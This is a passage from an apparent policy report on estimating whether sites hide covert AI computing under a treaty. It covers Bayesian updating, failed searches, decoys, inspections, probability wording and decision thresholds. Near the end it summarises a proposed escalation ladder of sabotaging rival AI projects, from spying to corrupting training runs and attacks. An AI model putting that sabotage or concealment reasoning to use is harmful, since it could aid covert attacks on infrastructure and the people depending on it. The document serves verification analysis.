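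Neither gap in 2026 is statistically significant, but the two sides may still differ in skill. The spring comparison had only 99 questions, and its 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten, so adding weak forecasters made the pooled forecast worse.

Other tests point the same way. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed that one system was indistinguishable from superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same of several systems in July 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems came first, second and fifth in a Metaculus competition that ended in September. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had argued a year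 earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close. (He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.)

Good Judgment disputes the July result because the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who mostly worked alone. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Both sides have an interest in the answer, but old human forecasts can't easily explain the improvement on Metaculus, because the professionals there answer the same new questions as the bots.

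The rumour about the broker's building differs from most tournament questions, and it has no market price to start from. Tournament questions are mostly about events that will become public within months, and there is often a market price or an expert forecast to work from. Good Judgment notes that in an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

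Weighing evidence also requires conditional probabilities, such as the chance of seeing chillers if the building is a cold store. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

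Standard accuracy scores would not show whether a model can find rare sites. Many tests use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the invented country with a million sites, a model that gave every site a 0% probability would miss all 100 covert facilities and still get an almost perfect score of 0.0001.

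For now, an analyst could use a model to suggest innocent explanations or to add one more forecast to the pool. Several models that agree shouldn't count as several independent opinions, because they learned from much of the same text.

### The case against putting numbers on it

The 23% in the worked example is less precise than it looks, because it combines several guesses. People who repeat it later sometimes forget that the 100 was one of them, which is a good reason to give ranges. But an analyst who just writes "suspicious" has made the same guesses without showing them. With numbers, a colleague who knows the customs data can object that 30% of innocent sites have such anomalies, not 10%, and everybody can see the answer fall to 9%.

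Adversaries are a more serious problem, because likelihood ratios from past cases hold only if nobody is producing the signals on purpose. Suppose a state wants to exhaust or embarrass the inspectors, so it builds 20 decoys, each with a planted rumour, a strange invoice and a hall full of electric heaters. The decoys would add 20 innocent sites to the last row of the worked example, so only three of the 33 matching sites would be covert and the probability would fall to 9%.

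The same decoys would also fool an analyst who used no numbers, and using numbers at least lets an analyst include decoys as a hypothesis. The cost of faking a signal helps the analyst judge how likely a decoy is. Planting a rumour costs almost nothing. Running 15 MW of heaters for a year would cost about US$8 million at six cents a kilowatt-hour, which a state could afford for a few sites but hardly for thousands. An agency should also keep its ratios secret, since an adversary could use a published formula to choose which signals to fake.

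The hardest objection to answer is that the analyst may have left out a hypothesis. Suppose an analyst considers only two explanations for a building, a covert facility at 5% and a cold store at 95%. A heat pattern then appears that 60% of covert facilities would show but only 1% of cold stores. This raises the probability of a covert facility to 76%. If the analyst had also considered a cryptocurrency mine, with a prior of 10% taken from the cold store's share, and 90% of mines show the pattern, the probability of a covert facility would be only 23%.

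The usual remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else". If the analyst had given it a prior of 10% and a 50% chance of producing the pattern, the result would have been 34% before anybody thought of mines. That is much better than 76%, but the 10% and the 50% are both arbitrary. The critics are right that no formula can supply the missing explanation, but someone who has worked on the estate might supply it if the analyst asks what else could be in the building.

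## What does it mean when a search finds nothing?

The invented site with a rumour, an odd trade record and an unusual heat pattern had a 23% chance of being covert. An agency with that much reason for suspicion will probably take another photograph, ask for records or try to send somebody inside. Most of these searches find nothing, either because there is nothing to find or because they miss it. If the search finds nothing, the 23% should fall, and it should fall further the more likely the search was to find a facility that was there.

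### The failed-search formula

Let p be the probability before the search and d the detection probability. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

- New probability = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

The numerator is the chance that the facility exists and the search missed it. The denominator is the chance of finding nothing for any reason. Out of 100 sites like this one, 23 would be covert. A search with d = 0.3 would find about 7 of them and leave 16 among the 93 sites where it found nothing, so the probability would fall only to about 17%. A search with d = 0.9 would leave about 2 among the 79 sites where it found nothing, so the probability would fall to about 3%.

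| Detection probability | Starting at 5% | Starting at 23% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 21% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 17% | 86% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% | 11% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 3% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 8% |

The formula assumes the search never produces a false alarm. If innocent sites also show the sign, its absence is less informative. In the earlier example, a new picture of the broker's building had a 60% chance of showing chillers if his facility existed and a 20% chance if it didn't. A picture without chillers therefore has a likelihood ratio of 40% ÷ 80% = 0.5, and it would lower the probability of his claim from 5% to 2.6%.

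Repeating a search helps only if the second attempt could succeed where the first one failed. Two searches with d = 0.3 that miss for unrelated reasons, such as cloud on one day and a badly chosen angle on another, would together lower the probability from 23% to 13%. But if 40% of covert sites have no cooling equipment that a camera can see, d can't exceed 0.6 however many photographs the agency buys, and the probability can't fall below about 11%.

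### Estimating the detection probability

The best way to estimate d is to run the same search on sites whose contents are known. Koopmanschap and Barten describe one such test of a data-centre classifier built by Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to show that d is zero for small sites, since a method that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

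The broker's 15 MW building is just above the size at which the classifier worked. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis and assumes nobody is deliberately hiding the facility. They think no one can fully rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. The analyst therefore needs the value of d for a hidden data centre, which might be 0.3 even if d is 0.9 for an ordinary one.

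A sensor's d can also change over a facility's life. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds that heat is unlikely to reveal an underwater site unless the water is very shallow or calm. According to the paper, a finished site would probably be much harder to find than one under construction. An agency that started watching after construction ended would therefore have missed its best chance of finding the site. Maintenance might still give the site away, so the paper suggests listening with small underwater microphones.

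Searches of public records can have a very low d. The diverted shipments that C4ADS found are worth well under 1% of the trade implied by Epoch AI's median estimate. If an analyst searches similar records for the logistics company and finds nothing, their confidence in the broker's claim should hardly change.

### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002–03

In the 1980s Iraq ran a large secret programme to enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found no diversion of the material Iraq had declared. They were right about that material, but Iraq was doing some of the secret enrichment research elsewhere in the same complex.

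An analyst in 1990 could have learned from the inspection rules that inspectors checked only declared material, and concluded that d was close to zero for secret plants. Anyone who took a clean inspection report as reassurance about all of Iraq was overestimating d for secret plants. With a prior of 30% and a d of 0.02, a clean report would have lowered the probability of a secret programme only to 29.6%.

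Intelligence agencies had more trouble estimating the d of their own searches. Iraq put much of its effort into calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the United States had used to enrich uranium in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Analysts who were looking mainly for centrifuge parts could easily miss them. They could have lowered d to allow for a method they hadn't considered, but they had no way of knowing by how much. After the Gulf War, a defector and satellite images helped inspectors find trucks carrying calutron parts, and Iraq admitted the programme in July 1991.

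The inspectors in Iraq in 2002–03, who found no banned weapons, could enter any site without notice. Their chance of detecting a real violation, d, depended on the claim they were checking. An enrichment plant needs large buildings and a lot of power and leaves traces of uranium, so three months of inspections had a good chance of finding one. The inspectors could easily have missed a few vials of a biological agent hidden in a home refrigerator.

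People who believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction could therefore fairly argue that the inspections might have missed a small stock, but they still had to lower their estimate. An analyst who started at 90% and gave the inspections a 60% chance of finding any weapons that existed (d = 0.6) should have dropped to 78%. If d was 0.97 for the occupiers' search after the invasion, finding nothing should have lowered the estimate from 78% to about 10%.

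The agencies' own claims also contained a clue about d. If an agency is confident that a certain building holds weapons, it should expect a surprise visit to find them. The British claim that Iraq kept moving the material would have been more convincing if officials had made it before the inspections began and said which lorries or roads to watch.

### When "they would hide it" is a fair point

Concealment makes searches less likely to succeed, so it is reasonable to use a lower d for a competent and determined government. But however good the concealment, a failed search can only lower the probability that the facility exists or leave it unchanged.

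The 23% for the invented site can be split to show this. Suppose 15 points belong to a facility with ordinary secrecy, which the search would find 90% of the time, and 8 points to an expertly hidden one, which it would find 10% of the time. After the search finds nothing:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Facility with ordinary secrecy | 15% | 2% |
| Expertly hidden facility | 8% | 8% |
| No facility | 77% | 90% |

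After the search finds nothing, the total probability that a facility exists falls from 23% to 10%. Believers are right that if there is one, it is probably expertly hidden. But an analyst who keeps the total at 23% by moving all 15 points into the second row has changed the prior after seeing the result.

A claim can't be tested if every possible result supports it. Suppose an analyst says that chillers would be evidence of a secret data centre, but then treats missing chillers as evidence that the government hid them well. No photograph could then count against the claim. This violates Bayes' rule, because if finding chillers would make a secret data centre more likely, not finding them must make it less likely, even if only slightly. An analyst who expects concealment should therefore say before the search which signs the government could hide, which it couldn't, and how much hiding them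 would cost. For example, the government could put chillers inside a building, but it would still need electricity to run 10,000 H100s.

### Beijing Military City

The newsletter article *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* applies the concealment argument to a real construction site. Its author, Joe Webster, suggests that a huge military complex near Beijing could hide a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, but was giving his personal opinion.

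The site became widely known through a Financial Times report of 30 January 2025, summarised in SAN's *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*. It covers about 1,500 acres some 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing, and US intelligence sources expect it to be a wartime command centre with bunkers for China's leaders (AsiaNews, 2025). Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, said that the images suggest several underground facilities linked by passages, but that a fuller assessment needs more data (quoted in Taiwan News).

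Webster argues that the complex has plenty of room for a data centre, that its military purpose would explain the guards, and that a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. He also thinks developers would want one giant campus, because training across separate sites is slower. He says there is "no public evidence" of large-scale AI computing there, but he bases this on a preliminary review by a non-specialist. He adds that a government committed to a covert programme would try to hide any evidence.

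The last point is true, but it doesn't make the project any more likely. Webster's review probably had a low d, partly because builders install cooling equipment late, so finding nothing is only slight evidence against his suggestion. The evidence for it is also very weak. At the Ajman project's ratio of floor space to power, a site with 100,000 H100s would need only about 2.5% of the 1,500 acres, and many military bases have that much room.

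The guards and bunkers fit a command centre just as well. A former US intelligence official told the Financial Times that the complex would probably replace an ageing command centre in the Western Hills, according to Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon*. So the likelihood ratio of the public evidence is close to 1. Efficiency is a good reason to prefer a single campus, but a government that cared most about secrecy might split up the training even if that made it less efficient.

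Taiwan News also reports that nobody had seen a military presence at the site. Soldiers may not arrive until the builders have finished, so the lack of sightings doesn't show that the command centre is a cover story.

The suggestion is still testable, provided its supporters accept in advance that some observations would count against it:

- The power lines and substations serving the finished site can supply only a few tens of megawatts, and it has no power station of its own. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 MW.
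- The lake freezes in winter at the same time as its neighbours. A lake loses very roughly 30 watts per square metre for each degree of extra warmth, so 150 MW of waste heat would keep a lake of one square kilometre about 5 °C warmer than normal.
- Images from before the roofs went on show small rooms and thick walls, without the long open halls that servers usually occupy.
- Contractors' records include blast doors and communications equipment, but no large orders for chillers or transformers.
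- Investigators trace so many of the world's AI chips that too few remain to fill the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million are still unaccounted for, so this test can't yet exclude a cluster of 100,000.

The power supply is the best of these tests because a large cluster can't run without it, although buried cables could hide part of it. None of the five tests would rule out a small computing centre, which a modern command post would need anyway. Webster's suggestion is a reasonable prompt to check the power lines, but almost no public evidence supports it.

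### Choosing the next check

An agency with limited time should choose its next check by asking what it would do differently after each possible result. The usual way to express this is:

- Value of a check = chance that the result changes the decision × benefit of the better decision − cost of the check, including delay

Suppose the agency will accuse the operator of the invented site if the probability rises above 50%, and close the file if it falls below 5%. The figures below are also invented. A "sign" is cooling equipment in the image, restricted servers in the records, a verifiable inside detail from the interview, or the chips found during an inspection.

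| Check | Sign appears if covert / if innocent | Probability if it appears | Probability if it doesn't | Chance of changing the decision | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image | 60% / 40% | 31% | 17% | 0% | Days |
| Records request | 30% / 2% | 82% | 18% | 8% | Weeks |
| Source interview | 40% / 5% | 70% | 16% | 13% | Weeks |
| On-site inspection | 95% / 1% | 97% | 1.5% | 100% | Months |

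The image is the cheapest check, but on these figures it is worth nothing because the agency would do the same thing whatever it showed. The site already has an unusual heat pattern, so cooling equipment would be no surprise even if the site had no illegal compute. If the agency were willing to close the file at 20%, an image without cooling equipment would be enough to close it, and the image would be the best value for money.

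A records request here means a demand for documents from a bank, a utility or a server maker. Judging by the C4ADS figures, searching public databases would be much less likely to succeed. The interview is somewhat more likely to change the decision, but a dishonest source could have learned the "inside" detail from somebody else. If both checks fail for unrelated reasons, the probability drops to about 12%, which is still too high to close the file.

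The inspection is the only step sure to change the decision, provided the operator lets the inspectors in. But the inspection may come too late, since 10,000 H100s would need only days to complete a training run that the MIRI draft forbids. For this site, the agency should start the records request and the interview together, and prepare the request for access while it waits.

Investigators should also consider which checks would warn the operator. The operator won't notice a satellite pass, but may hear about a demand to the local utility the same afternoon. Moving 1,250 servers takes time, but an employee can delete invoices in minutes, so investigators should copy the records before doing anything conspicuous.

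### Inspecting a suspect site

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six include challenge inspections, which let one party demand a visit to a site it suspects. They list these visits among the ways of checking what chips in monitored facilities are doing, but an analyst with a suspicious warehouse needs inspectors to have access to undeclared sites. They conclude that the proposals in general pay less attention to finding hidden capacity than to controlling known capacity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), however, has a separate group for covert projects in its catalogue of 28 verification mechanisms.

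The MIRI draft would use member states' intelligence to supplement the work of its own technical body. Scher and colleagues cite the special inspection that the IAEA demanded in North Korea after member states gave it intelligence about undeclared plutonium. The intelligence justified the demand but couldn't compel North Korea to allow the inspection. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

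The draft also borrows a rule from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the parties use their own satellites and other remote sensors and agree not to interfere with each other's. The treaty went further and banned deliberate concealment from these sensors, though it didn't require either side to change its existing construction practices. A similar ban in an AI agreement would make some hiding a violation in itself. Covering a cooling yard after a satellite had photographed it could be evidence of a breach even if nobody counted the chips. But a government that had always built its data centres underground could still claim to be following normal practice.

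Baker and colleagues say that if the operator refuses an inspection, the other parties could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make refusal itself a procedural violation. This is a sensible treaty rule, but it doesn't help an analyst estimate how likely the site is to be covert, since North Korea also resisted a visit to the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, which were empty.

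However, the rule could make refusal better evidence of guilt. If 80% of guilty operators and 40% of innocent ones refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of only 2. If penalties persuade most innocent operators to admit inspectors, so that just 5% still refuse, the ratio rises to 16. Baker and colleagues want verification to protect models, data and code from theft. This would help because an innocent company may refuse inspection to guard its secrets. Inspectors who want to know only whether 10,000 cards are in the building could count servers and read the electricity meter without seeing what the chips are computing.

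Even a very thorough inspection of the building the broker named could miss the facility, because he may have named the wrong one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the cards are on the estate as he says, and a one-in-five chance that, if so, they are next door to the building he named. Even if the inspection would find anything in that building, its d can't be above 0.8, and a clean result would leave about a 1% chance that the cards are somewhere on the estate. The request for access should therefore cover the whole estate.

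## How should confidence be stated, and when is it enough to act?

A request to inspect an industrial estate usually needs approval from a minister or senior official, who may read only half a page about the site before deciding. That half page should state probability and analytic confidence separately. Probability is how likely the claim is to be true. Analytic confidence is how well founded the analyst's judgement is, which depends on the quality of the sources and how much of the reasoning is guesswork.

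Suppose two sites each have a 17% probability of being covert, the same figure as for the invented site after a search found nothing. For the first, the analysts have records of several hundred similar sites, 17% of which proved covert, and they have made every check they can think of. For the second, they multiplied several guesses together. A single interview could move the second estimate to 60%, but probably only a visit to the building would move the first one much.

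Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that confidence is most useful to a decision maker when it describes how much the estimated probability could change with more information. An official who hears that an estimate of 17% is unlikely to change has little reason to wait. If another week's work could change it a great deal, waiting may be sensible.

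Official definitions are broader. After the Iraq failure, American agencies began adding a text box to their estimates that defines three levels of confidence. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reproduces it. High confidence generally means the information is good or the question allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not good enough for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is questionable or fragmentary, or the analysts have serious concerns about the sources. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) bases its ratings on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

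ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as directive ICD 203, forbids American analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule makes sense because someone who skims "we have high confidence that a covert facility is unlikely" may remember only "high confidence" and "covert facility".

### From "serious possibility" to percentages

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds the agencies had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

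Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so they had agreed on the wording but not the probability.

In his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed fixed meanings for five phrases: "almost certain" (93%, ± about 6 points), "probable" (75%, ± 12), "chances about even" (50%, ± 10), "probably not" (30%, ± 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, ± 5). The current American and British scales each have seven bands.

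| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
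| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales look alike but can cause misunderstandings between allies. A claim with a 40% probability is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also leaves gaps between its bands, and the invented site's original 23% falls into one of them.

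Neither scale suits a search for rare sites. The American one goes no lower than 1%, and the lowest British band covers everything up to 5%. In the country with a million industrial sites, a site's probability started at 0.01% and rose to 1% when a rumour named it. A British analyst would have to call both probabilities a "remote chance", although one is a hundred times the other.

Kent also noticed that calling an important claim "improbable" when it has a 30% chance of being true will probably sound more negative than the writer intends. He thought writers could avoid this by adding a few words. In a report about a possible hidden data centre, the simplest addition is the probability itself.

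Specialists may also define these words differently. Kent found that photo-interpreters called a building's function "possible" if it was more likely than the other functions they had considered, and "probable" if the others seemed quite doubtful, so their "possible" corresponded to his "probable". An analyst who receives an image labelled "possible data centre" should ask what the label means before using it in a calculation.

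Kent wanted to keep the word "possible" for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate. By this rule, an analyst could write that it is possible the broker's AI laboratory is training a forbidden model, without giving odds. This is honest about the lack of evidence, but the official still has to decide what to do, and in deciding will act as if the claim had some rough probability.

### How readers understand the words

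Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions. Publishing a scale that defines these expressions doesn't solve the problem if readers never look at it.

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of showing readers the American scale. They divided 924 people recruited online into four groups. The first group read statements with the official range in brackets, such as "very unlikely (05–20%)". The second could click to open the full table, the third could see the range by moving the mouse over the phrase, and the fourth had no guide. The researchers measured how well each person's interpretation matched the official meaning.

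Without a guide, an average of 32% of readers' interpretations matched the intended range. Printing the range in brackets raised this to 66%, and neither of the other methods helped substantially. It is therefore better to print the numbers in the sentence, because few readers will look them up. Even with brackets, about a third of interpretations didn't match the range. The participants were members of the public, and officials who see the scale every week may do better.

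Expressing probabilities in words loses information even when readers understand the words perfectly. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 exact percentage forecasts from a tournament on world politics and rounded them to match the bands of common verbal scales, including the one American analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The result didn't depend on extreme probabilities or on questions about the very near future.

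Rounding probabilities to verbal bands can make a weak search look fairly good, as the invented site shows. The failed search lowered the site's probability from 23% to 17%, which in American terms is a change from "unlikely" to "very unlikely". A reader who takes the middle of each band will think the probability fell from 32.5% to 12.5%. A search would need about a 70% chance of finding a real facility to have that effect, but this one had only a 30% chance.

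Evidence from Canada suggests that intelligence analysts' probabilities can be accurate enough to state precisely. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts' calibration was very good. For example, events they considered 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. Their main error was underconfidence. They were usually right when they favoured an outcome, and could have used probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. They were more underconfident in difficult forecasts and in those that mattered most to policy.

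These results are good evidence that careful people can assign meaningful probabilities to political events. They are weaker evidence that people can do the same for hidden facilities, because an analyst who gives a building a 17% chance of being covert may never find out whether it was.

### Several numbers for one compound

In the spring of 2011, American officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Intelligence officers had followed his suspected former courier to the compound. Much of the evidence was also consistent with someone else living there, such as a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

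President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was there. According to the accounts that Friedman and Zeckhauser collected, the head of the CIA team on the case said 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most of those present said about 80%, but some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

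If Obama had given equal weight to estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, he would have reached an average of 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain the logic with two urns that look the same, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of getting red. Acting as if the chance were 50% would mean believing that the 40% urn was the more likely pick, and nothing supports that. They conclude that a range of probabilities always implies a single number.

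Equal weights are only a starting point. The lowest estimate, 40%, came from a "red team" assigned to argue against the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would give it less weight. Some colleagues suspected that the team leader, who gave the 95% estimate, had become too attached to his theory. Leaving out both estimates gives an average of 70%, almost the same as before, so 50% is hard to justify from the numbers Obama heard. He may have chosen it because people often fall back on 50/50 when a question is complicated, or because caution made him give too much weight to the low estimates.

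Averaging experts' estimates can give a badly wrong answer if the experts have seen different evidence. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, two analysts each start out thinking a war is about 5% likely. One learns of secret arms imports and raises her estimate to 30%, and the other learns of large unannounced air exercises and raises his to 40%. Anyone who knew both facts should probably go above 40%, but the average is 35%. This wasn't a serious problem for Abbottabad because, according to Morell, everybody was looking at the same intelligence. He thought the differences in their estimates came from past experience. His own included the mistaken estimates of Iraqi weapons that relied on Curveball, and he had been cautious about partial evidence since.

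Bin Laden was in the compound, but this doesn't prove that the team leader's estimate was the best, because events with a 60% chance also happen most of the time. Only a long record of estimates could show whose were the most accurate.

Jeffrey Friedman later said, in a radio interview transcribed by WUSF (2014), that the advisers could instead have agreed on one figure, a weighted average of their views, and told the president separately how much confidence they had in it. Analysts are also better placed than a president to choose the weights, since they know which colleague was playing devil's advocate.

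### Why officials have resisted numbers

The best-known American attempt to replace words for probability with percentages began in January 1976. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that year, asked why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. The DIA added percentages to selected reports to show how probable each judgement was, along with letters to show confidence in the source material (A for high, B for medium and C for low).

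After the trial, the DIA asked 750 readers what they thought. Only 128 replied, and most liked the percentages but showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the DIA extended the percentages to all major judgements in one series of reports and dropped the letters. Marchio finds that the practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years longer. It ended partly because the officials who had pushed for it left their jobs.

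Many users of intelligence hadn't wanted the change. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 readers and producers found little concern about words such as "probably", although the interviewees admitted that different readers understood these words differently. This is hard to reconcile with the DIA's survey, unless those who replied to it were mostly readers who liked numbers.

The most common objection to percentages is false precision. Analysts in the DIA trial warned that a percentage could make a hunch look like a measurement. The UK government still gives this reason for using words, since most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. The concern is fair for a figure such as 17.4%, but "highly unlikely" already means 10–20% on the British scale, and "about 17%, with low confidence" gives the reader both the estimate and a sense of how rough it is.

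Don Mathis, then a DIA analyst, made the more practical criticism that percentages didn't always work well because some analysts had too little training and nobody consistently tracked the accuracy of their judgements. Both problems are real, but they are reasons to train analysts and keep records. An agency can't check its analysts' calibration if their reports contain only phrases like "may well", because no outcome would prove such a phrase wrong.

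That may also be part of its appeal. An analyst who wrote "5%" about a site that turned out to be covert will face criticism, even though one in twenty sites given that estimate should be covert. Agencies could reduce the fear of such criticism by judging analysts on many estimates at once.

Kent called his opponents "poets" because they expected language to give little more than a general impression. He admitted they had one very good point, that many readers are poets too and won't notice a carefully chosen probability. The bracketed ranges that Wintle's group later tested may be the best answer, because such readers can read the words and ignore the ranges.

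### When is a probability high enough?

A probability can't tell an official what to do without some estimate of the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, F the cost of acting if it is false, and M the cost of failing to act if it is true. Someone who acts has a 1 − p chance of paying F, and someone who holds back has a p chance of paying M. Acting is cheaper on average if:

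- (1 − p) × F < p × M

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

- p > F ÷ (F + M)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%. If missing a real facility is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

The next table applies the formula to the invented site at 17%. The costs are invented too, and only their ratios matter.

| Action | F | M | Threshold | Average cost of acting | Average cost of holding back |
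|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 | 19 | 5% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Public accusation | 10 | 10 | 50% | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Attack | 190 | 10 | 95% | 158 | 1.7 |

An inspection of an innocent site wastes some time and annoys its owner, so a 17% chance is more than enough to justify one. A false accusation damages the accuser's credibility and may end cooperation on other sites. An attack on an innocent site can't be undone, and it could kill people and start a war. Among sites with a 17% chance of being covert, almost five would be innocent for every covert one.

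For each action, M should include only what the government would lose by choosing the next best option instead. M is lower for the accusation and the attack because a government that rejects them can still inspect. People who argue for an attack often compare it with doing nothing, which makes M too high and the threshold too low.

M also has to include the harm caused by acting when the claim is true. Bombing a real facility could provoke retaliation that does more harm than the facility would have done. M would then be negative, and the attack wouldn't be justified even if the claim were certain.

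The formula doesn't include analytic confidence. If the government must decide today, an estimate of 17% should lead to the same choice whether confidence in it is low or high. Low confidence matters when there is time to learn more, because another check could move the estimate across a threshold. It is also a good reason to prefer reversible actions.

The analyst should estimate p, and the officials should decide F and M. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against adjusting a probability to make a decision safer. Suppose an analyst thinks a site has a 30% chance of being covert but writes 10% because she is afraid the minister will order an attack. The minister also fears a war and has already set F high for that reason. The fear of war then counts twice, and the government may not carry out an inspection that both of them would have wanted.

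Obama ordered the raid on Abbottabad although he thought there was only a 50% chance that bin Laden was there, so his threshold for acting must have been 50% or lower. An estimate of 69% would therefore have led to the same decision. If his threshold had been 60%, he would have ordered the raid at 69% but not at 50%.

### The reactor in Syria

In April 2007 Israeli officials gave the US government photographs from inside a building near the Euphrates, in eastern Syria. American agencies concluded with high confidence that it was a nuclear reactor, which Syria was building with North Korean help. But they had only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel and no work on a warhead. Intelligence officials explained these judgements to reporters in April 2008.

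The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the building. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush writes that he told Olmert he couldn't justify attacking a sovereign country unless US intelligence agencies said it was a weapons programme. Bush proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Olmert rejected this, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

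The two governments had much the same evidence, but a wrong decision would have harmed them differently. A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel's existence, so M was enormous for Olmert. Bush had already invaded one country because of weapons that didn't exist, and a second such mistake would have been extremely damaging for the United States. Israel also had less time. Bombing a reactor after it had started running could spread radioactive material, so Israel might have lost the option to bomb it by waiting for better evidence about Syria's intentions.

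The phrase "low confidence" may also have caused confusion. It described how little the agencies knew about a weapons programme, not how likely they thought one was. The same officials said in 2008 that the reactor was poorly suited to producing electricity, which makes a military purpose more likely. An analyst could reasonably have thought a weapons programme 70% likely while having low confidence in that figure. A president who hears only "low confidence" could easily assume the probability is low too.

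A similar gap could arise with hidden compute, between the claim that a building holds restricted chips and the claim that those chips are being used to train a forbidden model. An assessment should give each claim its own probability and confidence level, because an official may need only the first claim to demand an explanation but both to take more drastic action.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

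The most serious use of such an assessment would be to decide whether to damage another country's data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states are likely to do this. Wang also made the unchecked claim about DeepSeek's 50,000 H100s.

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals have both a reason and the ability to stop a state that tries to build superintelligent AI before anyone else. If the state loses control of the AI, everybody is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that expects its rivals to wreck its project has less reason to start one.

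Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of actions that starts with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run so that the finished model performs badly. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants come next, followed by physical attacks, which they consider probably unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities. They doubt that a state could escape these actions by building underground, because construction could take three to five times as long as usual and spies and hackers could still get in.

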